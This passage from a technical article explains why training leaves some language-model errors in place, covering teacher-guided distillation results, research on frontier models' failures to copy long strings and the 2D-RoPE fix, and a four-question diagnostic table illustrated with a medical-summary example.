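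$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.79. This makes the token less likely but doesn't identify a better one. The student therefore also trains with cross-entropy on the teacher's own correct solutions. This matters most for tokens the student would almost never sample. A correct token with a probability of one in a million would take about a million samples to appear, but cross-entropy immediately raises its score, with a gradient of nearly 1.

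For Qwen3-1.7B with a four-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy rose from 51.6% with GRPO to 55.4% in mathematics, and from 60.0% to 67.1% in programming. Using the teacher's token ratings on every question gave 51.4% in mathematics and 64.6% in programming. In another experiment, which used those ratings without a reward, Han and colleagues got their best result from the 3.6% of questions that the student failed in all eight attempts and the teacher solved in all eight.

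These results are good evidence that outside help should be directed at failed questions. They are averages over benchmarks, though, and don't show how many questions the student originally couldn't solve but later did. Critiques that lead to a successful revision can also provide this help, but only if the model can follow them.

### When the architecture stands in the way

Even right answers don't help a model that can't represent the rule behind them. Copying a string is a good test, because cross-entropy reveals every wrong bit. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long. They also had the models turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three models made mistakes on texts well within their context limits. Accuracy fell as the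 strings got longer, often to well below 50%, and strings with many repeated passages were especially difficult.

Bounded weights limit how precisely a model can look something up. If attention scores can differ by at most $R$, one token's share of the attention when it competes with $n$ others is at most

$$\frac{e^R}{e^R + n}.$$

With $R = 10$, that is 96% among 1,000 other tokens but 2% among a million. Pasten and colleagues' theorem about compact models depends on the same limit.

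Copying is also awkward because the distance between the position where the model writes a bit and the original bit depends on the length of the string. In the format that Wen and colleagues analyse, this distance is six tokens for a string of four bits and seven for a string of five. They prove that no model with a single attention layer can copy every string of up to five bits if its attention handles position only through relative distances, as most current methods do. Such a model cannot determine the string's length at the last position.

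Two layers are enough to get around this. They prove that some two-layer model with weights of total size (norm) $\rho$ can copy all strings up to a length on the order of $\rho^2/\log\rho$. Doubling the size of the weights therefore nearly quadruples the guaranteed length. The proof doesn't rule out copying longer strings, and it doesn't show that training will find these weights.

This makes an absolute limit a poor explanation for the failures of large models, which Wen and colleagues attribute mostly to what training favours. A model can copy by position, or it can search the input for the last few symbols it wrote and copy whatever comes next. The second method can easily go wrong if the model has just written 101 and the input contains 101 twice, followed once by 0 and once by 1. In a small model they examined, the attention patterns showed a mixture of both methods.

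The loss corrected small models' copying errors at the lengths that training covered, but the models did not learn a rule that worked at all lengths. After training on strings of up to 100 symbols, they copied strings of that length almost perfectly, provided the training strings contained enough repetition. None of those with standard position methods could reliably copy much longer strings. Qwen3-8B still failed at copying after being fine-tuned on it.

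The proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, changes how the model represents position but not the loss. It gives every token a row and a column, and each line break starts a new row. If the copy is on the line below the original, each bit is the same number of columns away from its source, however long the string is. One attention layer can then copy the string. After training on strings of up to 100 symbols, one-layer models copied strings 1,000 times longer without error.

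Wen and colleagues also trained language models with up to 1.4 billion weights in this way, and these performed similarly to ordinary models on common-sense questions. Nobody has shown that this holds for much larger models. The basic version depends on line breaks, although another version learns where to start new rows. The comparison with GPT-5.5 and the others is also uneven, because the 2D-RoPE models were trained specifically on copying. Comparing the small models with each other is fairer, because they were trained on the same task with the same loss and differed only in how they represented position.

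### Finding out why an error stays

These cases suggest four questions to ask about an error that training has not removed. The cheapest test comes first.

| Question | Test | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signal's value change when we remove the error? | Score the output with and without the error | Give the grader more information or improve it |
| Does a useful gradient reach the responsible weights? | Take a few training steps and see whether the error becomes less likely in similar cases | Change the weighting, or add a loss that reaches those weights directly |
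| Does the model ever produce the right output? | Sample many answers | Add easier tasks or solutions from a teacher |
| Can the model represent the right output? | Train on right answers and test on new cases of the same length | Change the architecture |

When the gradient is missing in reinforcement learning, it is often because the model never produces the right output, so it makes sense to sample more answers before looking for a fault inside the network.

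The earlier example of a summary that drops the "not" from "should not take aspirin" fails the first test if the grader has only the summary. If the grader also has the patient's notes, it passes the version with the "not" and fails the version without it.

Suppose the model still drops the word after further training. Nearly all the groups of eight summaries consist entirely of failures, so those groups provide no gradient from the reward. We sample 1,000 summaries of the same notes, and three keep the word. At that rate, a group of eight contains a success only 2.4% of the time. Larger groups would help somewhat, but it would probably be more efficient to add shorter notes, on which the model succeeds more often, and some summaries written by doctors.

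Suppose the model then keeps the "not" in notes of 1,000 tokens but still drops it in notes of 20,000. This could be a limit of the architecture, or the training data may have contained no notes of that length. We can tell the two apart by training on long notes with correct summaries and testing on new long notes. If the model still drops the "not" despite plenty of such data, but keeps it in shorter notes with the same wording, the next thing to change is how the model handles long texts.
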